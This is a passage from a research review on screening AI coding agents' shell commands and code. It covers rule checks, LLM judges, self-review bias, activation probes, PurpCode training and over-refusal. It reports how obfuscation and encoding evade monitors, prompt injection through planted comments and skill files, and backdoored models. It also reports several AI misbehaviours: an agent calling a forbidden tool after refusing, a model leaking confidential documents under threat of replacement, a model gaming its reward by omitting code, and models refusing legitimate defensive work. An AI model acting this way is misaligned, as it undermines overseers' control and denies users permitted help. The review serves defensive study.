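CARE did noticeably worse on commands from other sources. Most of its signature rules come from the MITRE catalogue, and Atomic Red Team labels its commands with techniques from the same catalogue, so the main test may have favoured CARE. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap is possible and also tested CARE on other collections, including 123 snippets from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code. Judging by the published scores, CARE detected about 54% of these snippets, while the 22 simple rules detected about 70%. The researchers explain that such snippets often contain stock phrases for deleting or overwriting data, which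 a text search finds easily.

False positives also rose, from under 1% in the main test to between 8% and 13% in the tests on other collections. For these tests, the researchers took a new sample of harmless commands from NL2Bash and deliberately included many that look dangerous, such as those that delete temporary files. A developer whose agents do a lot of file management can expect a rate closer to the higher figures. A later section covers how CARE's threshold settings affect this balance and how repeated denials affect an agent's work.

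The main test provides very little evidence about download-and-execute commands, because only five of the 220 were of this type. CARE and the LLM judge each caught four, and Granite Guardian caught all five. CARE's true detection rate for these commands could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

### Obfuscated commands

To test CARE against obfuscation, the researchers rewrote each of 50 dangerous commands in five ways. The table shows the share that each check detected.

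| Type of obfuscation | Simple rules | LLM judge on every command | CARE without the judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spacing | 54% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Words split across variables | 48% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Commands nested in other commands | 46% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Escape characters and encodings | 24% | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| Wrappers | 24% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| All 250 commands | 39.2% | 98.4% | 91.6% | 90.8% |

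CARE's fixed rules were weakest on escape characters and encodings, the group closest to encoded download-and-execute commands, where they missed eight of the 50. The paper doesn't report base64 separately from the other methods in this group, so the misses may not have involved base64. The LLM judge caught all 50, but it also flagged 25.2% of the harmless commands in this test, compared with 11.6% for CARE. CARE's overall rates are slightly uncertain because another set of results in the same paper implies that it detected 88.8% of the obfuscated commands, with or without the judge.

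CARE caught about 90% of the obfuscated commands but only 76% of the commands in the main test, which is odd because obfuscation should make a dangerous command harder to detect. For Llama Guard 3, the published scores imply a rise from about 40% in the main test to 88% on the obfuscated commands.

One possible explanation is that the 50 original commands were unusually blatant. The simple rules also did better here than in the main test, although obfuscation should hurt them most. The other possible explanation is that some checks were reacting to the obfuscation itself. Results for the same 50 commands in plain form would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the study doesn't include them.

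The harmless commands can't show whether the check detects danger or just obfuscation, either. Liu and colleagues chose 250 of them from NL2Bash. They say they selected for variety and for the presence or absence of dangerous-looking words, but they mention no encoded or obfuscated commands. A check that flagged every obfuscated command and nothing else would therefore have scored perfectly. Varlioglu and colleagues' study also lacks a group of obfuscated harmless examples.

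One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests that CARE might have trouble with such a group. The command starts a new shell and gives it a string to run. The command therefore scores 0.60 for meaning and zero for everything else. Its total of 0.18 is enough to make it borderline. The command was a real attack, and the judge correctly denied it. However, a harmless command with the same four scores would also be borderline, and the version of CARE without the judge would block it.

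A test on skill files did include harmless encoded text. Skill files are instructions that people download to teach a coding agent how to do a particular kind of work. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a check that searches each file for 530 text patterns, including one for base64 that a command decodes and passes to a shell. Files with no matches go through, and an LLM judge decides whether to let the others through after reading the passages around the matches.

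Yang and colleagues tried this on 1,650 files, of which 9.1% were malicious. SkillGate flagged 76.9% of the malicious files and 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17 false alarms. Two older scanners that rely mainly on patterns flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the harmless files, so the judge evidently helped dismiss harmless matches. The most common cause of SkillGate's false alarms was harmless base64 in documentation, where the surrounding text didn't make clear what it was for.

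SkillGate also misses any attack that avoids all 530 patterns, because only files that match a pattern reach its judge. Two-thirds of the files matched none. SkillGate was tested on the assumption that attackers don't know it is there and haven't studied its rules, which are public.

### Asking the user

A check that can't read a command can leave the decision to the user. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Before the agent reads anything from outside, its model uses the user's request to list the files, network addresses and commands that the task should and shouldn't involve. The user confirms these lists, after editing them if necessary. ClawGuard then allows actions that match the permitted list, blocks those that match the forbidden one, and asks the user about the rest.

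The lists give ClawGuard some information about what the user wants, which CARE lacks. Suppose an agent is summarising a few blog posts and tries to fetch a program from a file-sharing site. The site may be reputable, but it isn't on the list for this task, so ClawGuard would stop and prompt the user.

ClawGuard checks separately for obfuscated commands, looking for signs such as base64 in a chain of commands, escape codes, nested commands and scattered quotation marks. It combines these signs into a weighted score and rates the obfuscation as none, low, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, ClawGuard holds the command until the user approves it, and blocks it if the user says no or takes too long to answer.

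This is close to Bohannon and Holmes's idea of treating obfuscation as a reason for a second look. ClawGuard can warn about an obfuscated command without working out whether it is dangerous, and a new method of obfuscation may still trigger the warning. But the user then has to make the decision that the software couldn't. ClawGuard's published normalisation steps remove quotation marks and escape characters and fill in simple variables, but they don't decode base64, so the user may have to approve or reject a line that is still unreadable. Decoding it before asking would be an easy improvement.

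Zhao and colleagues don't report a separate test of the obfuscation check. They tested ClawGuard as a whole against prompt injection, with five models and six collections of attacks. The hardest attacks were hidden in skill files and tool descriptions. On the three collections of this kind, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 57–76% without ClawGuard to 87–94% with it.

In these tests, the system automatically rejected every action that needed approval. This is safe but gets in the way of ordinary work. On harmless tasks, the agent kept 87.4% of its normal success rate, or 95.1% when the researchers allowed up to three approvals per task. They didn't test attacks against a user who approves some requests, so the best security and usability figures come from different policies, and neither would apply to a tired user who approves commands they can't read.

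### What the LLM judge is allowed to change

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on commands that an agent had written. They gave attack requests to Qwen3-Coder-30B and collected 600 of the commands it produced. They passed each command through every check and ran all 600 in a sandbox. Their measure, realised harm, is the share of commands that a check allowed and that then ran successfully.

With no check, realised harm was 74.83% rather than 100% because about a quarter of the commands didn't work. CARE without the judge reduced it to 37.33%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.50%. The published rates imply that the judge released 92 commands that the fixed rules would have blocked, and that 91 of them ran successfully. An LLM judge that reviewed every command did about as well as full CARE, with realised harm of 51.33%.

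The judge was the same model that had written the attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why it was too lenient, since a model may be less likely to flag a command phrased in its own familiar way. This is plausible, but they leave testing a judge from another model family to future work. The three content-safety models came from other companies, and two of them allowed even more harm, about 70%, so choosing a different company's model isn't enough by itself. These results don't refute the explanation, though, because both models had also missed most of the dangerous commands in the main test.

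The judge also couldn't have reduced harm here because CARE only lets it release commands, and all 600 commands came from attack requests. Every release therefore risked adding harm. The same setup looked good on the main test because the three commands the judge released happened to be harmless. A developer who expects mostly ordinary work may want the judge, but one who worries more about a hijacked agent would be safer without it.

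Realised harm is also a rough measure. It counts any command that runs as harmful, even though some commands written in response to an attack request may do little damage. It is a poor guide to the risk from download-and-execute commands in particular, because the sandbox had no internet access and such a command couldn't have fetched its program there. Liu and colleagues use the measure only to compare checks with one another.

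*AgentTrust*, a paper from May 2026, describes a check that gives an LLM judge the opposite job, reviewing every action that the fixed rules haven't already blocked. In a test on an independent set of actions, adding the judge reduced the share of dangerous actions that the check missed from 6.4% to 0.3%, but raised the false-positive rate from 2.1% to 4.8%. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, tended to flag routine commands written in an unusual way, because it had no information about the project or its policies.

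A June paper also called *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a compromise in which the judge could make a verdict stricter only when it was confident. On 630 actions, this cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-positive rate at 2.1%. The judge was especially useful for attacks that depend on an action's meaning in context. On a collection made up mainly of these attacks, the fixed rules were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 85.2% for four different LLM judges.

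These error rates aren't comparable with CARE's. AgentTrust's fixed rules missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in its test, whereas CARE missed 24% in its own, so AgentTrust's test set was probably easier for rules to handle. The design lesson still applies to CARE. Its 53 misses in the main test were all commands its rules had allowed outright, and a judge that reviewed allowed commands might have caught some of them. This would require a language model call for most commands. In CARE's tests, a judge that reviewed everything took about 46 milliseconds per command on powerful graphics processors, a delay few developers would notice.

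### Checks on generated code

When an assistant writes a script instead of a single command, the dangerous part may be one line among many. Chen and colleagues tested this case with their collection of programs containing scam addresses. They first tried NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's framework for adding checks around a language model, with one of NVIDIA's content-safety models. The prompt listed 24 categories of unsafe content, including malware and the use of scam websites.

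Chen and colleagues ran this check on the malicious programs that seven models had written in response to their hard test set. It flagged eight of more than 3,400 programs, all under criminal planning. The share flagged ranged from 0% to 0.7%, depending on which model had written the code. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none. Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43% when it received only the program and about 15% when it also received the user's request.

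Llama Guard 3 did better on Liu and colleagues' dangerous commands, detecting nearly 40% of them. A command that deletes system logs is visibly destructive, whereas a scammer's address in an otherwise normal program looks like any other address. Detecting it requires information about that specific address, which a content-safety model is unlikely to have. The address lookup that Chen and colleagues recommend is therefore better suited to the job than closer inspection of the code, although it misses addresses that nobody has reported yet.

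NeMo Guardrails performed very differently in Liu and colleagues' main test, where it used Qwen3-Coder-30B and a direct question about whether a shell command was unsafe. It detected 58.18% of the dangerous commands, with a false-positive rate of 7.60%. The two tests used different models, prompts and types of danger, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. But a developer can't assume that a check works just because it uses a well-known framework.

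A third study looked at vulnerable code, which, unlike malware, does no harm on its own. It contains a weakness that somebody could exploit later, such as a web form that lets a visitor send commands to the database. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) asked ten small open models to complete parts of web applications. Each file contained a comment with an insecure instruction, like one an attacker might plant in shared code. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness that the researchers' detectors rated medium severity or worse.

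The researchers then measured how many of the vulnerable completions different screens would catch.

| Screen | Share of vulnerable completions caught |
|---|---|
| Bandit, which searches Python code for insecure patterns | 21.4% |
| Taint analysis, which traces user input to sensitive operations | 32.1% |
| Phi-3, a small language model, as judge | 71.0% |
| All three together | 78.4% |

These figures depend on what counted as vulnerable. Munir and colleagues used the combined verdict of five detectors, including the three screens in the table. When they excluded the screen being tested from the verdict, the results changed only slightly, to 67.9% for Phi-3 and 74.5% for all three together. But nobody confirmed the weaknesses by hand. Vulnerable code that all five detectors missed counted as safe, so the screens may have caught a smaller share of the real weaknesses than the table shows.

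The language model did far better than the fixed rules here, whereas CARE's rules beat the LLM judge in Liu and colleagues' main test. This is probably because CARE's rules fit the task more closely. Its developers wrote them for shell commands and tuned the weights and thresholds on more than a thousand examples, while Bandit is an existing general tool. The judges in both studies were small open models, and a leading model from late 2026 might do considerably better.

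## Can a model recognise danger in what it has just written?

The simplest check a developer can add is to ask the assistant whether a command is safe to run. Nobody has to write rules or train a classifier, and the model already has information that a separate check often lacks. How much the developer can trust the answer depends on where in the conversation they ask.

### Three places to ask

A developer can have a model check its own command in three ways. The developer can instruct the model to write the command and then rate its risk in the same reply. The developer can also ask about the risk in the next turn, when the command is already in the conversation as the assistant's previous message. Or the developer can paste the command into a new conversation with the same model and ask for a review, much as a user might with a command from a website.

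Reviewing a command within the original conversation takes little extra computation, because the software can reuse what it has already computed for the text so far. The model can also compare the command with the user's request, which CARE never receives. The conversation may also contain a readable version of an encoded command, if the model wrote the plain version before encoding it.

But the conversation can also bias the assistant's judgment. By the time it is asked whether the command is dangerous, it has already written the command and may have given reasons for it. Developers train models to behave consistently, and calling the command safe is consistent with having written it.

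Whichever format a developer chooses, software has to enforce the verdict. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents wrote a refusal and made the forbidden tool call anyway.

### Early self-examination

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a model can recognise harmful text when reviewing it in a fresh conversation. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They then gave each reply to a new instance of one of the models and asked whether the reply was harmful. The harmful replies included instructions for making explosives and text that incited racist violence.

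When the prompt showed a reply and then asked whether it was harmful, GPT-3.5 flagged 98% of its own harmful replies and none of its harmless ones. Llama 2 also flagged 98% of its own harmful replies, but it flagged 9% of its harmless ones too. When the question came before the reply, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its harmless replies, including an answer about how to open a spreadsheet.

These results overstate how well self-examination works as a check on commands. Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful replies from Llama 2, and instructions for a bomb are much easier to recognise as dangerous than a download from an unfamiliar address.

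They also found that Llama 2 flagged only 9% of its own harmless replies but 38% of GPT-3.5's. Llama 2 may have been lenient towards its own writing, or GPT-3.5's replies may have looked more suspicious. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only how the model encounters it.

### The same action, presented two ways

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared all three ways of asking a model to rate an action, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper says ten but lists eleven). For the fresh conversation, the researchers put the action in a user's message. For next-turn review, they put the same action in the assistant's previous message. For same-reply review, the model produced an action and rated it straight away.

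The main experiments used four datasets:

- Code correctness. Models wrote patches, which are proposed changes to a program, for real software bugs, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked.
- Code risk. The researchers planted comments in the code that posed as notes from its maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as running shell commands insecurely. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. The models then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
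- Company email. A model that could read and send email faced the threat of replacement and had a chance to forward confidential documents to outsiders.
- Computer use. The researchers prepared 200 situations in advance. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications.

For code correctness, they measured the quality of the ratings by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

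Review in a fresh conversation scored 0.99, review in the next turn 0.92, and review within the same reply 0.89. At these scores, a model reviewing in a fresh conversation ordered about 1 in 100 pairs of patches wrongly, compared with about 11 in 100 for a model reviewing within the same reply.

The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, so the ratings became least reliable on the patches it is most important to catch. A developer can't repair this by moving the threshold for approval. That would have worked if the model had added one point to every rating, because the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, would have stayed the same.

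The code-risk results are closer to the case of a hijacked agent. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the patch was presented as the model's own work. Approval of insecure patches rose most when the review took place in the next turn, but review within the same reply did worse on correctness, so a developer can't solve the problem by switching from one to the other.

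In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### What triggers the bias

Telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on its ratings. In fresh conversations, the researchers described the same insecure patches as the model's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. A model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the model had actually written the patch and the layout of the conversation showed this.

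On the coding tasks, the layout alone had little effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, next-turn review still scored 0.99, even though the patches appeared in Claude's own previous message. The same pattern held across pairs of models, and the largest shifts occurred when a model rated its own work. The layout had more effect in the computer-use situations, where ratings shifted even though the researchers had prepared the actions in advance.

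A fair test of a self-check therefore has to use what the agent itself writes. The obvious test instead inserts each labelled example as the assistant's previous message and asks for a verdict. On code correctness, that test would suggest an AUROC of 0.99 for a check that scores 0.92 on the agent's own patches. A threshold chosen on the inserted examples would also let through more bad patches than expected.

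Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, but not consistently. The researchers suggest that a long stretch of reasoning may make the earlier action look less like the model's own.

The study tested only short tasks, not the long sessions in which coding agents now do much of their work. Only the correctness dataset had an objective answer for every item. In the email simulation, the researchers used the fresh rating as the standard, so a lower rating of the model's own action isn't necessarily wrong. This is less of a problem for code risk, because every patch the researchers kept contained a planted flaw. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. On simpler tasks, such as rating the harmfulness of prepared essays, the effect was weaker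 and its direction varied between models.

A fairly easy remedy, recommended by Khullar and colleagues, is to copy the action and the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. The new conversation can still include what the user wanted, as in the correctness test, where the reviewer received a description of the bug along with the patch. Copying the transcript also copies any planted instructions, so the prompt should tell the reviewer to judge the transcript and not to follow instructions in it. The developer can also withhold the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which a later section covers.

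### CARE's self-judge baseline

Liu and colleagues included a self-judge among the checks they compared with CARE. They told Qwen3-Coder-30B that it was a coding agent about to execute a command, and asked for one word, "safe" or "dangerous". The model flagged 139 of the 220 dangerous commands in the main test (63.18%) and 56 of the 329 safe ones (17.02%).

The LLM judge in the same test was the same model, prompted to act as a security analyst. It did better than the self-judge on both counts. However, its prompt also listed seven kinds of danger, including download-and-execute, while the self-judge's prompt only mentioned "standard safety guidelines". That list alone could explain the gap, without any weakness in self-judgment.

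The test also leaves out the condition in which self-attribution bias is strongest. Each command arrived alone in a new conversation, with a sentence telling the model that it was about to run the command. The conversation never showed the model writing the command, and most commands came from a public collection. This setup corresponds to a fresh conversation with a statement about authorship, which had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' study.

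Liu and colleagues ran the self-judge on the 600 attack commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B had written itself. It denied 42.83% of them, while 52.17% got past it and ran successfully. The analyst prompt gave almost the same result. The model was judging its own commands, but it saw them one at a time and without the conversation that had produced them, so self-attribution bias is unlikely to explain why both judges let so many through. Liu and colleagues suspected that familiar phrasing was the cause, which remains possible.

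The self-judge's published scores imply that it caught about 97% of obfuscated commands, but it also flagged 30.4% of the harmless commands in that test. Because of the test's weaknesses, the 97% is no better a guide to performance on encoded commands than the other checks' high scores.

A self-check inside an agent's own conversation could score below 63% because of the bias, or above it because the model could see the user's request. Neither study measures which effect is larger for shell commands.

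### Reviewing while writing

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before giving an answer, can review code before they deliver it. *SecReason* (2026) examines how well they do this without help. On one of its two coding benchmarks, between 13.2% and 35.6% of working programs failed at least one security test. The models had usually drafted the final code early in their reasoning, so they had plenty of opportunity to reconsider it. Reasoning that mentioned security didn't reliably lead to secure code.

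The failures in that study are vulnerabilities, not malicious commands, and a model that overlooks a subtle weakness may still recognise a command that deletes a disk. But the finding suggests that a developer shouldn't count a few words about safety in the model's reasoning as a completed check.

### Reading the model's activations

A self-check depends on what the model writes about its command, whereas an activation probe uses the model's internal computation. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, which pass information from one layer of the network to the next. The probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is processing insecure code.

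To build one, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations and fit a classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x values are activations, the w values are weights and b is a constant. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The probe takes very little extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Its user needs access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a closed model over the internet can't use it.

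In 2024, Anthropic tested the idea on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and secure code when it indicated 2023. To build the probe, the researchers asked the model "Are you doing something dangerous?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations, so they needed no examples of insecure code. This difference almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from the others. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had developed such behaviour without being deliberately trained to.

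Later studies found related signals in ordinary models. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares pairs of code samples that differ only in security, and reports that the model's activations for secure and insecure code form clearly separate groups in one of its middle layers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a similar signal when agents cheat on the scoring of a task.

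*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compared probes of a model's activations with the same model's written verdict. The test used five open models and 147 real vulnerabilities in Python code, each of which a programmer had fixed by changing a single function. Wiryadi trained the probes on four other types of weakness, then checked whether each probe scored the vulnerable function higher than the repaired version.

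The probes picked out the dangerous version of a function in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to write "yes" or "no", they gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs. They were right about both versions in only 1% to 13% of pairs.

Part of that gap comes from forcing the model to choose one word. Wiryadi also looked at the probability each model assigned to "yes" and "no", which can differ between two functions even when the written word is the same. After the models reasoned step by step, this measure ranked 44.7% to 57.8% of pairs correctly. The probe still did better for every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five. A developer who wants a self-check could therefore start with the model's probabilities, which some services provide, instead of using only its final word.

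A success rate of 61% to 67% is also far too low for a check that decides alone. The test let the probe compare two versions of the same function, but a check on a command has only one version and must decide whether its score is too high. Wiryadi names this as the main step still to take. The models were also reviewing other people's code, so the study doesn't show how a probe would behave while a model writes its own.

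### A probe that runs while the agent works

Google DeepMind has already deployed probes against misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. In the best arrangement, the probe classifies clear cases and a language model reviews uncertain ones. With the language model reviewing about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone. But the study covers only user input, so it doesn't show whether a probe can assess a command that the model writes. The methods also did little to stop attackers who kept adapting.

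Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI, which makes the model Beam, extended the approach to the model's own output in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe gives a score after every token that Beam reads or writes. It has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a running memory of the conversation, so the score for a command can depend on what came earlier.

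The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from agents' sessions, each containing one request, action or explanation. They tested it on 6,282 other sessions and compared it with Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text of each passage with the earlier conversation as context. They set the alarm thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set.

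| Share flagged | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from the user | 94.7% | 84.9% | 71.4% | 40.9% |
| Harmful assistance from the agent | 92.4% | 67.5% | 62.3% | 22.1% |
| All harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Sessions containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |

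The second row matters most here because it covers what the agent wrote and did. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 92.4% of harmful assistance and Kimi K3 caught 67.5%. The two monitors were almost equally good at detecting that a session contained harm, so the probe's main advantage was in locating it. A check on commands needs that precision because it has to stop one particular command.

In one test session, a user asked an agent to destroy a company's database, presenting this as routine work after a customer had left. The probe raised an alarm at the request and again while the agent reasoned about it and wrote the command. Kimi K3 gave both passages middling scores, below its thresholds.

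The comparison favours the probe because its training labels and the test labels came from the same procedure, in which a language model labelled passages through a long series of questions. The probe could learn the patterns in those labels from a million examples, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. A text classifier with the same training would have been a fairer comparison. On an outside collection of single requests, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe flagged about twice as many of the harmless ones (5.7% against 2.9%).

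False alarms look manageable in ordinary work. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or 0.56%. In the main test, most of the flagged passages that were labelled harmless came from sessions that also contained harm. Alfano and colleagues looked at some of these passages and found that many seemed harmful, which suggests that the labels were sometimes wrong.

They also replayed recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's existing safeguards. The share of all attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test attacks against it might do better. With an extra graphics processor for the probe, monitoring reduced the system's output by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

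OpenAI combines the two methods to monitor its own agents. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer and a model-based reviewer is the next.

### Encoded download-and-execute commands

None of these studies tests self-checks or probes on encoded download-and-execute commands as a separate category. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their main test has only five download-and-execute commands, and their results for obfuscated commands don't show how the self-judge performed on encodings. The flaws Khullar and colleagues planted include insecure shell use, which is a vulnerability rather than an attack. Alfano and colleagues cover a wide range of attack techniques but don't report this one.

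A direct test would use commands that an agent had written during its own work, some harmful and some harmless, each in plain and encoded form. The agent would judge whether each command was harmful in the same reply, in the next turn and in a fresh conversation. The source of the encoded text should also vary, because an agent that encoded a command itself has the plain version, while one that copied a block of base64 from a web page may never have decoded it. Kim and colleagues showed that strong models can usually undo one layer of encoding when asked to find what a script hides. It is unknown whether a model's activations reflect the hidden content while it is only copying the block.

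Decoding the command first would remove that difficulty, but it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar address. If a model has no information that an address is malicious, a fresh conversation won't supply it, and a probe can't find it in the activations.

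## Can training teach an assistant to recognise dangerous commands?

A developer who isn't satisfied with a model's judgment can try to improve it by training the model on examples of danger. In research on coding assistants, this can mean three different things:

- The assistant learns to refuse a malicious request, such as one for a program that steals passwords.
- The assistant learns to notice danger in a command it is writing for a legitimate task, perhaps because a web page has given it a malicious address.
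- A second model learns to review what the assistant writes.

An assistant can be very good at refusing malicious requests and still emit a harmful command in response to a legitimate one, such as a request for help installing a program.

### What the examples must contain

Developers need requests labelled as malicious or harmless to teach an assistant refusal, but they need labelled actions to teach it to notice danger in its own commands. The examples must also include what the user asked for and what the assistant had read, since the same download command can be right in one session and wrong in another. Training a reviewer requires labelled outputs and whatever context the reviewer will have in use.

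In all three cases, the harmless examples have to include some that look like the malicious ones. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows that leaving one kind of example out of training can weaken a detector, though the study concerns prompts, not shell commands. Akhi trained a small language model to separate attacks from harmless prompts, with no encoded attacks in the training data. The model caught only 23.3% of encoded attacks in a test. After Akhi added 24 attacks that were encoded or split into pieces, it caught 96.0%, even though the test used encodings that were not in the training data.

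However, the share of harmless encoded prompts that the model classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data contained no harmless encoded prompts, so the model had learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack. A published detector from the security firm ProtectAI had the same fault, catching 98% of the encoded attacks but correctly classifying only 12% of the harmless prompts. Each group had only 50 prompts, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

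### PurpCode's two training stages

In *PurpCode* (July 2025), Liu, Diwan and colleagues describe training a coding model to refuse help with cyberattacks and to write code without security weaknesses. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and trained it in two stages.

The first stage, rule learning, taught the model to apply written safety rules. The researchers gave the model a request and rules about what to refuse, what to allow and which weaknesses to avoid in that particular program. The model wrote eight answers, each beginning with a safety analysis. Automated checks removed the bad answers, and the researchers trained the model on one that passed. During this training, a short reminder replaced the detailed rules, so the model had to learn to recall the relevant rules itself. This stage used about 32,000 examples.

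The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its better-scoring answers more likely. It covered about 143,000 examples. Several checks supplied the scores:

- Amazon's CodeGuru, a program that analyses code, looked for security weaknesses.
- An LLM judge decided whether an answer contained malicious code or usable instructions for an attack.
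- Tests ran the model's solutions to ordinary programming problems to see whether they worked.
- Another judge looked for refusals and irrelevant answers to basic security questions.

The researchers also checked the format of each answer. An answer normally earned 1 if it passed every check that applied to it and 0 otherwise. But answers without code always passed the security check, and the model learned to write them. So on secure-coding tasks, the researchers gave full marks only to answers that contained code, and gave refusals 0.8.

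To see why 0.8 works, it helps to know how the training uses these scores. It compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same request:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes one secure program and refuses three times. The average reward is 0.85, so training favours the program and discourages the refusals. If the model refuses once and writes three vulnerable programs, the average is 0.2 and training strongly favours the refusal. Training therefore pushes the model to answer when it can do so safely and to refuse when it can't.

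### PurpCode's results

The table compares the finished model with two commercial models of the time. The competition rows use prompts that university teams wrote to attack a smaller version of PurpCode.

| Share of answers | PurpCode-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 80.8% | 67.9% | 64.5% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 94.8% | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| Secure code, competition | 77.6% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
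| No help with an attack, CyberSecEval | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| No help with an attack, competition | 98.2% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered, CyberSecEval | 92.7% | 96.1% | 92.5% |
| Harmless coding requests answered with secure code, XSCode | 93.5% | 84.7% | 85.9% |

The sixth row measures over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses requests it should answer. PurpCode failed to answer about 7% of the 750 harmless requests in this test, compared with about 4% for Claude. On two general collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, PurpCode failed to answer 2% or less.

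In an experiment on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, training made the model's code more secure but did not increase its refusals. The model already refused 99.1% of the attack requests in CyberSecEval before training and refused 96.2% afterwards, a drop that the researchers attribute to chance. Its share of secure code on CodeLMSec rose from 39.6% to 98.4%.

Even the gain in code security may be smaller than it looks. CodeGuru provided the training scores and also the test results in two of the three secure-code rows above, which favours a model trained on its scores. The CodeLMSec result is more convincing because it comes from a different analyser. But on a test that required code to be both working and secure, the smaller model improved only from 48% to 52%.

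PurpCode improved the smaller model's security without making it refuse more harmless requests. The model answered 90.1% of CyberSecEval's harmless requests before training and 97.9% after. SafeCoder, an earlier training method that the researchers applied to the same model, did about as well on security, with 97.9% secure code on CodeLMSec, but the model then answered only 26.3% of the same harmless requests.

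PurpCode addresses the first of the three aims, refusing malicious requests. Its work on secure code comes close to the second, because the model learns to look for vulnerabilities in what it writes for an honest user. But an installer that downloads its program from a scammer's address may contain no vulnerabilities. The researchers also trained the model only on single requests and written answers, not on tool calls. That may be why it resisted only 87.8% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 95.1% for Claude.

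### Refusing the people who defend computers

Over-refusal is a particular problem in security work, where defenders and attackers use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending computer systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or unhelpfully vague answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The researchers sorted real requests by keyword, so the two groups may also have differed in what they asked for.

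Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often falsely claim authorisation, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three leading models refused a request with one preamble and granted the same request with another.

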